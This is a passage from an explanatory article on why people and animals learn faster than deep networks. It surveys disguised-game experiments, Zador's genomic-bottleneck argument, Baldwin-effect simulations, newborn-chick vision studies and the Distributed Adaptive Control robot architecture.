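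| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Players without help took about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points. The video could have taught people a series of moves to copy, but the manual mostly described the objects and the goal. Tsividis and colleagues therefore think players used the information to form a model of how the game works, and then planned with it.

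Blurring the animals in Frostbite made no significant difference, although hiding meanings in the platform game more than doubled the time people needed. One likely reason is that knowledge about real birds is little help in Frostbite, where a bird can push a person along. The blur also left the water, ice floes and igloo recognisable. The two results may not conflict, because the Frostbite scores varied so much. Based on the confidence intervals, the blur could have raised the average score by about 340 points or lowered it by about 215, more than half of the normal score.

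### Intuitive physics and psychology

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used Frostbite to argue that people and deep networks learn in different ways. DQN reached less than 10% of the professional tester's score after 924 hours of play. A later version eventually reached 83%, but its score after two hours was still close to that of random play. In an informal test, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and then scored 7,810 and 6,710 points within 20 minutes, beating the tester's average of 4,335.

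Their explanation is that people quickly build a causal model of a game, including its objects, how they affect one another, and the player's goal. A person can reuse that model for a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last moment. DQN would need retraining because the values it stores depend on one particular reward.

Lake and colleagues propose that people build these models quickly because they already have intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. By about two months, infants expect objects to continue to exist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. Infants also expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. In later levels of Frostbite, a polar bear follows the player, and someone who interprets this as pursuit will avoid the bear even if it has never caught them.

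The game experiments test this only in part. Dubey and colleagues showed that assumptions about objects save time, but they did not test intuitive psychology. In the blurred version of Frostbite, all movement remained visible, so players could still see how things behaved. That result fits the proposal but does not test it directly.

Lake and colleagues take no position on whether this knowledge is inborn or learned, and experiments with disguised games cannot show which it is. The experiments measure how much worse adults play when they can no longer use an assumption, and the result would be the same whether they had inherited that assumption or learned it in infancy. People must learn about ladders and keys, which are human inventions, but the origin of the assumption about objects is much less clear.

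Dubey and colleagues point out that their ranking matches the order in which children develop this knowledge. Infants have a basic notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They do not recognise individual objects quickly or tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. Early appearance suggests an inborn basis but does not prove one, since a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things. Experiments with newborn animals can control that early experience.

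Several commentaries on the paper by Lake and colleagues discussed where a machine should get such knowledge. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues (2017), in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, argued that deep networks could learn it. Summerfield and his co-authors (2017) agreed that agents need internal models, but wanted agents to form them with as little hand engineering as possible. Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017), in *Avoiding frostbite*, stressed learning from other people, which fits the higher scores of players who had watched the video or read the manual.

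### Counting a lifetime of experience

A reviewer of the paper by Lake and colleagues objected that DQN and a human beginner are not attempting the same task, because the person has spent years on problems with overlapping structure while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. They argued that people are fast because they never start from scratch, so machines should not have to either. If so, the ratio of 924 hours to two is weak evidence of which learns better from a given experience.

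An early attempt to give a network relevant experience helped only a little. Lake and colleagues describe an agent that first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play per game. In new games, it then needed one or two million frames to reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. This saved about 14 hours per new game, but the preparation had taken about 240 hours, and people still needed only minutes.

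The argument resumed in 2026 over self-driving cars. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche argued that teenagers do not really learn to drive in 30 hours, because they start with nearly two decades of experience of the world. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that the comparison was unequal, but thought that current algorithms still lacked something important. Knoche conceded that a few ideas were missing, particularly about how to train a world model that keeps learning and transfers to new situations.

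Knoche nevertheless gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years without a break is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours of driving but less than a fifth of the time a 17-year-old has spent awake. If the agent could do this, counting a person's whole life as training would remove the gap in this case, but nobody has run the experiment.

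In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts all of a person's experience from birth to age 16 and still estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Sixteen years contain roughly 93,000 waking hours, so his estimate implies between 93 million and 930 million hours of driving data. However, companies may have used more data than a network requires, especially if they can collect it cheaply.

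Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion. He thinks sight, hearing and touch might raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He doubts that this extra input explains human intelligence, because blind and deaf people receive much less of it and are just as intelligent in general. The writer Gwern Branwen makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and adds that most sensory input is redundant, as when someone sits looking at a computer screen.

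Evolution could count as even earlier training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of weights in a leading model. This is evidence against people inheriting detailed knowledge, but general assumptions could still fit. A programmer, for example, needs only a few lines of code to make a convolutional network share its weights across an image. Patel also suggests that evolution may have found good settings and learning signals for the brain.

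Branwen thinks that networks learn about as efficiently as people in fair comparisons, including tests that prevent people from using their prior knowledge. The disguised platform game gives this view little support, since people still seem to have needed far fewer actions than the agent. But that agent had no earlier training, whereas some of the evidence Branwen cites involves networks that had already learned from other tasks.

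Patel's strongest reply is that people learn new skills more efficiently than models even after both have been prepared. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, he argues, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each skill they want a pretrained model to acquire. If prior knowledge explained the whole difference, a well-prepared model should learn its next skill from few examples. Branwen points to cases where models do, such as learning an unfamiliar language from a single book. But the model's weights do not change in such cases, so, unlike a person who has studied the book, it can use the language only while the book is in its prompt.

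## Inborn wiring in animals and networks that inherit a starting point

Experiments with adult players cannot separate what people inherit from what they learned as infants. Young animals make the question easier to study because many act competently before they have had time to learn much. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) uses them to argue that animals' efficiency comes mostly from wiring present at birth, and much less from a superior learning algorithm, which is where AI researchers have looked for it.

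### Zador's argument

The argument starts from how soon after birth animals can function. A colt walks within hours, a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

Zador argues that learning from data cannot explain this. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to collect that many in a year. Unlabelled experience is much more plentiful, and Zador accepts that a powerful algorithm for learning from it may exist. But while humans spend an unusually long time learning, many other animals have to cope after 100,000 seconds of life, a little over a day. He doubts that any algorithm could teach them enough by then.

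He concludes, partly by elimination, that much of their behaviour comes from the genome. He also cites direct evidence from closely related species of deer mice, which dig burrows of different length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

Natural selection should favour such inborn skills. Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and it reproduces sooner. Learning is the better strategy when it improves adult performance, for example because the environment changes. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

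Inborn wiring and learning also work together. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, already form a map of the space. The pups are born with the tendency to make maps, but what they learn for each map depends on the place they explore.

### Why a genome can hold only rules

Zador's next step concerns how much a genome can specify. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes would allow a whole byte per nucleotide.)

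The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome encoded nothing else and the list omitted connection strengths.

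This limit does not apply to a small enough animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of the connections between them needs about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome could hold about 200 million. Mammals must instead inherit rules for growing a brain. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

Zador suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" may be an advantage. Engineers often start a network from the weights of one trained on another task, and those weights can include details useful only for the old task. Rules short enough to fit in a genome would have to be more general. He notes that one lungfish species has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so human genomes could have been larger if that had helped. This is weak evidence, since a longer genome need not contain more instructions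 for the brain.

### A small network that generates a large one

Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They gave every unit of a large network a binary label. A small network, which plays the part of the genome, takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all the large network's weights. The small network has far fewer parameters than the large one has weights, so it cannot store each weight separately and has to capture patterns among them.

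In each round, the large network trains on the task, the small network learns to approximate the resulting weights, and the approximation becomes the large network's new starting point. After 500 rounds on each of two image tasks, Shuvaev and colleagues measured how well a newly generated large network performed before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained, without compression |
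|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets 10% on either task. Shuffling the generated weights also reduced accuracy on the digits to 10%, so the networks' performance depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their general size.

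The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In the Atari game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all of its trained performance at about 3,500-fold compression, with a genome of roughly 900 numbers. However, training had only about doubled the network's score, so there was not much skill to preserve. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, allowed much less compression before performance declined, but it ran well in its first episode at 4.9-fold compression.

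These networks began with a large advantage, but on the photographs they did not learn faster afterwards. From 76% onwards, a generated network improved at the same rate as an ordinary network trained to 76%, so the inherited weights saved only the training needed to reach that level.

Results on new tasks were mixed. Starting from weights generated for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing, but starting from weights generated for photographs cut the time to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the photograph network's weights worked equally well, but the small network needed only about a hundredth as many parameters. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the direct copy after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower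 than starting from random weights.

The HalfCheetah results best support Zador's suggestion. Networks trained in the ordinary way often moved the cheetah oddly, such as by sliding it along on its back, whereas the compressed networks made it run conventionally. When Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50% stronger, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner. Compression seems to have removed tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

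### How learning can guide evolution

Shuvaev and colleagues describe their method as biologically unrealistic, because what the large network learns goes back into the genome. An animal's learning does not change the genes it passes on. But learning can still affect which genes spread, as Hinton and Nowlan showed with a very simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

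Their imaginary organism has a network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations is useful, and nearly correct ones give no benefit, so evolution has no gradual path to the answer. The odds of guessing it are the same as in the chain of 20 left-or-right choices. Each connection has its own gene, which can fix it correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave a switch for the organism to set by guessing.

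*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) gives the numbers used in the simulation. Each of 1,000 individuals gets up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are switches. An individual cannot overcome a wrong gene, so only those with none can succeed. A random individual has a 0.75²⁰ chance of having none, or about 0.3%, so about three in the first generation can succeed.

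Those three have about 13 switches each, which gives about 8,000 settings to try. Averaged over all possible numbers of switches, roughly one random individual in 1,800 finds the useful network during its life. If each individual had only one guess, the figure would be one in 1,048,576. A thousand guesses improve the odds nearly 600-fold, which fits Hinton and Nowlan's claim that one learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing a new organism.

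An individual that succeeds on guess g has a fitness of

$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections correct has 20. With eight switches, an individual needs 256 guesses on average, and success on guess 256 gives it a fitness of 15.1. With four switches the average is 16 guesses, for a fitness of 19.7. Having more correct genes therefore brings more offspring, even though the offspring inherit none of their parents' switch settings. In the words of Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to a "partial, and otherwise useless, subset of the required genes".

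Hinton and Nowlan found that populations of learners solved the problem with far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, while populations without learning never solved it. The learners still kept many switches, because an organism with only a few left can set them so quickly that it gains little from losing them.

For this reason, Fontanari and Santos argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To see whether the learned solution became inborn, they ran the model until every individual was genetically identical. The whole population acquired all 20 correct genes in 16.7% of runs, compared with an estimated 9 in 100 million without learning. The successful runs took 2,026 generations on average, or about two million individuals, which is more than the number of possible networks. They also found that about 250 guesses would have worked better than 1,000,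 because when learning is too easy there is little pressure to replace it with correct genes.

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged how artificial their example is. If useful intermediate forms exist, evolution can proceed step by step, and the effect matters less. The organism must also already be able to recognise the right network when it finds it.

### Evolving the starting weights

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) applied the same principle to networks that learn by gradient descent. Each network in a population trains briefly on the task, and its score after training determines its chance of reproducing. Its offspring inherit the weights it had before training, with small random changes. Selection should therefore favour starting weights that let a network learn quickly.

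An inherited starting point sped up learning on a supervised task, in which a network had to learn facts about eight plants and animals, such as that a canary can sing. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data, while one with 4,000 generations of ancestors needed 148, although it was no more accurate before training.

The result was much weaker in reinforcement learning, where the task was to keep a pole balanced for up to 1,000 steps. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent or ordinary evolution reached 1,000, but after 2,000 generations the specially evolved network lasted about five steps, no better than an untrained one. Midler and Pan Vazquez see signs of hidden learning, because the network chose between left and right consistently and agreed with trained networks slightly more often than chance, 56% and 60% of the time in two example comparisons. They measured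 faster learning only on the supervised task, so the pole experiment provides no evidence that the evolved network needs less experience to learn.

### Wiring that works without trained weights

An evolutionary algorithm can also search for useful wiring without searching for weights. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) began with sparsely connected networks and made random changes, such as adding a connection, inserting a unit, or changing how a unit responds to its input. They tested each network with six values of a single weight shared by all its connections, and kept designs that scored well on average and had few connections.

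The table compares the best evolved designs with standard networks on three simulated tasks. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over 100 trials.

| Task | Wiring | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole and balance it | Evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| | Standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walk on two legs | Evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
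| | Standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Drive a racing car | Evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| | Standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

With the best shared weight, the evolved networks balanced the pole after a few swings, walked inefficiently, and drove wildly but competently. Their wiring encodes relationships between inputs and actions. In the pole task, for instance, connections from the position input push the cart back towards the centre of the track.

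The networks fail when every connection has its own random weight. Gaier and Ha first tried to evolve wiring that would work with such weights, and for a while they thought they had succeeded, but a bug in their code had given all the connections the same random weight. That accident led them to the method they published. The network driving the car also relied on earlier training, because a pretrained network had reduced each image to 16 numbers.

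*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* shows that wiring alone can encode a usable policy, but it does not measure whether such wiring speeds up later learning. After full training, standard networks scored slightly higher than the weight-agnostic ones on two of the three tasks. The follow-up paper *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports good subnetworks inside standard networks whose random weights never change. Finding these subnetworks still requires training, because an algorithm learns a score for every connection and uses the scores to choose which connections to keep.

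### The cost of evolution

All of these starting points came from a search that also used experience. Zador argues that animal evolution, too, succeeded only because it could draw on the lives of "quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years".

The artificial networks also depended on a lot of earlier training. Before Shuvaev and colleagues tested the "untrained" digit network, its predecessors had trained for 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or about 83 passes through the training set. An ordinary network needed about 20 passes to reach 98% accuracy. For the photographs, each of the 500 rounds consisted of ten passes, for a total of 5,000.

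Gaier and Ha's settings imply about 197,000 network evaluations in one search for pole-swinging wiring and 983,000 for walking. Each evaluation takes at least one episode for each of the six weights, so the searches used at least 1.2 million and 5.9 million episodes. Training the individual weights took up to 18.4 million episodes. The wiring search was therefore not unusually long for that experiment, but it was not sample-efficient.

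A large search cost can still be worth paying if many learners share it. If a search uses S episodes, N learners inherit the result, and each then needs L episodes of its own, the average cost per learner is

$$\frac{S}{N} + L$$

If finding a good starting point takes S = 1 million episodes and learning from it takes L = 100, the total for a single learner is 1,000,100 episodes, but the average across 10,000 learners who share the starting point is 200. Animals share a starting point across many learners in this way, and so can a company that sells many copies of a robot.

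Computers, however, can copy every weight of a trained network, so later copies need no practice on the same task. An evolved starting point is therefore worth the extra computation only if it helps on tasks that differ from the original one, and the evidence for that from Shuvaev and colleagues is mixed. Engineers can also avoid much of the search by copying the wiring of a real animal, since evolution has already done that search.

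Engineers also do not have to repeat evolution's methods. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the large network and its genome because it is much faster than random variation and selection. The search is still necessary, but it takes less computation.

### Newborn chicks and networks that see the same things

Zador's argument depends on newborns having too little data to learn from. Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University have tested this for one ability, recognising an object from a new angle, by showing chicks and neural networks the same things.

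Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a shape on one of the screens that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it and stay close to it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other, and measured where each chick spent its time. The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range of angles and from 11 new ranges.

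The group built a virtual copy of the chamber for the networks and recorded images from a camera moving through it. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used 80,000 of these images to train vision transformers, which lack the spatial assumptions of convolutional networks and have a reputation for needing huge amounts of data. The transformers started from random weights and learned, without labels, to give similar outputs for images close together in time. All but the smallest clearly matched or beat the chicks. Convolutional networks trained the same way beat the main type of transformer by 7.3%, so the built-in spatial assumptions may have helped but were not necessary.

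In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined how built-in structure and learning trade off. On their object recognition test, where guessing scores 50%, an untrained convolutional network with 10 layers scored 60.1% and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%, because each layer adds more built-in spatial processing. After training, the 10-layer network reached 88.9%, while the 34-layer network gained only 4.2 points, reaching 80.3%.

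A newborn sees more than it seems to, which partly explains the networks' success. If a chick's brain learns from ten images a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it receives about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. By this estimate, 80,000 images are about four hours of a chick's life. The rate is a rough assumption, and the transformers went through their images 100 times, but the networks did not need more distinct views than the chicks had.

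The networks had other advantages over the chicks. The researchers usually turned the networks' outputs into answers by training a small classifier on labelled images covering 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, then tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. With labelled images from a single range, the networks scored lower but well above chance, and the 2023 transformers still matched the chicks. In a stricter test without labels, most of the networks could still tell the familiar object from the new one, but the test showed only that they did better than chance.

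These results weaken Zador's case for inborn wiring in object recognition, since a general learner can apparently learn the task from a newborn's visual experience. They do not explain how a colt walks within hours of birth. The networks also learned passively from recorded images, while the chicks had to move around, choose what to look at, and form an attachment.

That attachment may need little special wiring. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* describes agents that grew up together and developed imprinting with only deep reinforcement learning and a reward for curiosity. This does not prove that chicks learn to imprint the same way. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) distinguish inborn visual preferences from learned ones in newly hatched chicks. Queen Mary University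 of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) describes a model proposed by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort, in which newborn animals combine several weak inborn biases to make good choices without experience.

Animals may also inherit some of their starting point outside the brain. In a conference talk, Samantha Wood of the Indiana group argued that perception and cognition can emerge when general-purpose networks control "structured, domain-optimized bodies" (Wood (2026)). A chick inherits the position of its eyes, a head that turns, and legs that carry it towards what it sees, all of which affect the data its brain learns from.

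## Reflexes under a learner: the Distributed Adaptive Control architecture

Before a newborn has learned anything, its body and reflexes determine much of what it experiences. Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), a theory of mind and brain that Paul Verschure and his colleagues have developed since the early 1990s, applies this idea to robots. A DAC robot starts with a few pre-wired reflexes, such as turning away after a collision, and learns from the experiences they produce. Reflexes can raise a robot's score by doing part of the task, but they make learning more efficient only if they also give the learner better data.

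### Three layers of control

In *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots*, Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas (2003) describe a DAC controller for robots that have to find targets without hitting obstacles. The controller has a reactive, an adaptive and a contextual layer.

The reactive layer contains the reflexes. A collision activates an internal state of aversion, which makes the robot turn away. A signal from a target activates a state of appetite, which makes it approach. Fixed connections settle any conflict between the two, and when neither state is active the robot keeps driving and exploring.

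The adaptive layer learns to recognise the sights that accompany these events. After several collisions with a yellow wall, for example, the robot turns away when it sees yellow. The activity of the internal states is

$$A_{IS} = A_{US} + W A_{CS}$$

where A_US is the input from the reflex sensors, A_CS describes what the robot sees, and W holds the learned connection weights. At each step, the weights change by

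$$\Delta W = \eta\, A_{IS}\,\big(A_{CS} - \gamma\, W^{T} A_{IS}\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate and γ is a constant. The term in brackets is the difference between what the robot sees and what it expects to see in its current internal state. Suppose there is one unit of each kind, η is 0.1, and the weight starts at zero. The first collision with a yellow wall (A_US = A_CS = 1) raises the weight to 0.1, and further collisions raise it until the sight of yellow is enough to make the robot turn.

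This learning depends on the reflexes. If the weights start at zero and no reflex fires, A_IS is zero and so is every weight change. A robot without reflexes could drive past yellow walls indefinitely and learn nothing about them.

The contextual layer stores sequences of events. It switches on only when the average difference between expected and actual sights falls below a threshold, so that the robot forms memories only once its perception is reliable. A short-term memory holds the last 25 notable events, each consisting of a sight and the action the robot took. When the robot finds a target, it copies this sequence into a long-term memory, which holds up to 64 sequences. From then on, the robot compares what it sees with the stored events and takes the action stored with the best match, unless a reflex is active. Using one event makes the next event in the same sequence easier to match,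 so the robot tends to follow a remembered route to its end.

### How behaviour changes perception

Verschure's group ran 1,000 simulations of robots with the contextual layer switched on and 1,000 with it off. For the first 2,000 steps of each run, the targets emitted a signal that triggered the approach reflex. They were silent for the next 5,000, and then the cycle repeated once. The contextual layer usually came into use around the start of the second cycle, and at about that point the robots that had it began to find many more targets per collision than the others.

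Perception also improved in these robots. The gap between what they expected to see and what they saw narrowed further, even though the contextual layer has no connection back to the adaptive layer. Verschure and colleagues concluded that the contextual layer influenced the adaptive layer through the environment, an effect they call behavioural feedback. A robot that follows remembered routes visits fewer places and sees fewer different things, so its adaptive layer has less to learn.

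They measured it with entropy, which is higher when a robot spreads its time more evenly over more places. Over a million steps, the contextual layer reduced the entropy of the robot's positions from 15.1 to 14.2 and that of its sensor readings from 7.95 to 6.80. Taken as bits, these reductions are like the robot dividing its time equally among about 19,000 positions instead of 35,000, and among about 110 sensor readings instead of 250.

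In another test, Verschure and colleagues froze the adaptive layer's weights at the values they had when a robot stored its first sequence. These robots could still store and follow routes, but they performed much worse. Part of the benefit therefore came from continued perceptual learning along the familiar routes.

The effect also appeared in a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in an arena with a yellow wall, coloured patches on the floor, and lights as targets. Without the contextual layer, the robot mostly followed the wall and reached the lights by chance. With the layer, it used the patches to find its way, and the highest probability of moving from one patch to another rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

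The reflexes were active in every version, so these experiments do not measure what they contributed. The design suggests that they matter because the robot stores only routes that ended at a target, and at first it reaches targets only through reflexes and chance. Behavioural feedback could also do harm, because a robot that keeps repeating its first successful route collects little data about better ones.

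### A test without the reflexes

A later DAC model does include an ablation of the reflexes, which removes them to see what they contributed. In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) combined reflexes with a simple reinforcement learner in a model they call control-based reinforcement learning. They tested it on the Battle of the Exes, a game about a separated couple who want to avoid meeting at the better of two coffee shops. Two simulated robots start each round facing two reward spots, worth 4 and 1 points in the high-stakes version and 2 and 1 in the low-stakes version. If both go to the same spot, neither gets anything.

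Each robot has a reflex that attracts it to the high reward, one that attracts it to the low reward, and one that steers it away from the other robot. The attraction reflexes set the speeds of the two wheels:

$$m_{\text{left}} = 0.3 + s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{left}}, \qquad m_{\text{right}} = 0.3 + s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}}$$

The sensor readings s rise as the reward gets closer. If the right sensor reads 0.5 and the left 0.2, the left wheel turns at 0.6 and the right wheel stops, so the robot swings right, towards the reward. The avoidance reflex uses the same formula with the signs of the sensor readings reversed.

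The learner makes one decision per round, based only on whether the robot got the high reward, got the low reward or tied in the previous round. It can pursue the high reward, the low reward, or leave the choice to the reflexes. It pursues one reward by switching off the attraction to the other. The avoidance reflex stays on, so two robots heading for the same spot can still steer apart. The learner is a table of nine probabilities (three situations times three actions), not a deep network. An action becomes more likely when its result is better than predicted.

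The table shows efficiency, the share of the available reward that a pair collected over 50 rounds at high stakes or 60 at low stakes. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone.

| Players | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model with reflexes and learner | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Reflexes only | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Learner only | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| People who could change course during a round | 0.84 | 0.85 |
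| People who had to commit at the start | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Two players choosing by coin toss would tie half the time and score about 0.5. The learner by itself did no better than that, while people who also had to commit at the start did much better. With the reflexes added, the model matched people who could change course.

This is a large benefit, but it is not clearly a gain in sample efficiency. The avoidance reflex prevents ties from the first round, whether or not the robot learns anything. Freire and colleagues suggest that avoiding early ties also helps the learner find good policies. To test that, they would need to compare the full model with one that has the same reflexes but chooses its targets at random. Removing the reflexes also removed the ability to change course during a round, so the ablation does not show how much of the benefit comes from these particular reflexes and how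 much from reacting in real time.

The match to human data also needs qualification. Freire and colleagues chose the model's learning rates and discount factor to fit that data. The model shared the high reward about as fairly as people did, scoring 0.68 against 0.69 at high stakes, but its behaviour was less stable. Its average surprisal, which measures how unpredictable each outcome was, was 1.09 at high stakes, compared with 0.56 for people. One reason Freire and colleagues give is that a person can grasp "take turns" as a single rule, whereas the model must learn separately what to do after each kind of outcome.

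### Episodic control

DAC's contextual layer resembles episodic control, the method behind the episodic memory systems that estimate a new state's value by averaging the results of similar states. According to *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018), Lengyel and Dayan proposed in 2007 that an agent could record its experiences and later imitate the action sequences that had earned high returns. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), from Google DeepMind, applied this to games with complex images. The agent stores the highest return it has obtained for each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest stored return.

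In the chain of 20 left-or-right choices, an agent without episodic memory needs about a million episodes to find the reward and roughly another million to learn the route. After its first success, an episodic controller has recorded all 20 choices and can repeat them in the next episode. This saves roughly a million episodes of learning, but the controller still needs about a million to find the reward. A suitable reflex could help with that search.

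Storing the best result works poorly when results depend on luck. Suppose one action always gives 1 point, while another gives 10 points once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise. The second averages only 0.1 points, but after one lucky try the agent remembers it as worth 10. Episodic control therefore works best in environments where the same action reliably has the same result.

### DAC-ML, step by step

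Freire, Amil and colleagues (2020), in *Towards sample-efficient policy learning with DAC-ML*, adapted DAC to the kind of simulated environment that machine learning researchers use. They present it as a response to the sample inefficiency of deep reinforcement learning, and cite the 380 million episodes of hide-and-seek as an example. The system works as follows:

1. The reactive layer moves the agent in a pseudo-random walk, so that it explores before it has any memories.
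2. The adaptive layer is a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. The agent pairs each compressed image with the action it took. If the reconstruction is too poor, it does not pass the pair on.
3. A short-term memory holds the latest 50 pairs. Each new pair replaces the oldest.
4. When the agent reaches a reward, it copies the contents of the short-term memory into a long-term memory, along with the size of the reward. The long-term memory has room for 100 sequences, or at most 5,000 pairs.
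5. At every step, the agent compares its current compressed image with all the stored ones. It multiplies each similarity by a trigger value, which is higher for a pair that comes directly after one it has just used. It then keeps only the pairs whose scores pass a fixed threshold and are close to the best score.
6. Each remaining pair contributes a value to its action. This value is the reward of the pair's sequence, divided by the largest reward among the remaining pairs and discounted according to how far the pair is from the end of its sequence. The agent adds up the values for each action and picks an action at random, with probabilities in proportion to the totals.

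For example, suppose the agent has just used the twelfth pair of a stored route, and the thirteenth now has a trigger value of 1.1. If the thirteenth pair's similarity to the current view is 0.95, it scores 1.045, which is more than a pair from another route with a similarity of 0.99. Now suppose two pairs pass the thresholds. The first pair's action is to go forward, and it comes from a sequence worth 2.5 points, with a discount of 0.8 because the reward is near. The second pair's action is to turn left, and it comes from a sequence worth 2 points, with a discount of 0.5. Their values are (2.5/2.5) × 0.8 = 0.8 and (2/2.5) × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent goes forward with a probability of two thirds.

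The rule for choosing actions never changes. The agent's behaviour improves because its memory fills with routes that led to rewards, and behavioural feedback then leads it to store more routes like them.

### The maze experiment

Freire and colleagues tested DAC-ML in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional simulator with tasks modelled on animal cognition experiments. The agent started each episode in a random corner of a maze with coloured walls and saw only what was in front of it. The only reward was at the centre of the maze, and its value started at 3 points and shrank with time. The researchers ran 20 simulations of 1,000 episodes each.

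DAC-ML reached its maximum reward within the 1,000 episodes, taking fewer and fewer steps to do so. It clearly outperformed an agent that only explored at random and a version of itself that treated the stored pairs as independent, and so had no preference for continuing a sequence. The entropy of DAC-ML's action choices fell steadily, which means it settled on a policy, whereas the version without sequences did not.

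The experiment provides evidence that storing and following sequences helps, but little evidence about the reflexes. DAC-ML's "reflex" is a random walk that does not respond to walls or rewards, and every agent in the comparison had it. The random explorer was the reactive layer working alone. To learn whether a built-in reflex reduces the experience an agent needs, Freire and colleagues would have had to keep the memory system and change how the agent explores.

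The experiment also did not include a deep reinforcement learning agent. One thousand episodes is far fewer than 380 million, but DAC-ML only had to learn to reach one fixed place. The paper left a comparison with other episodic methods to future work.

### Sequential Episodic Control

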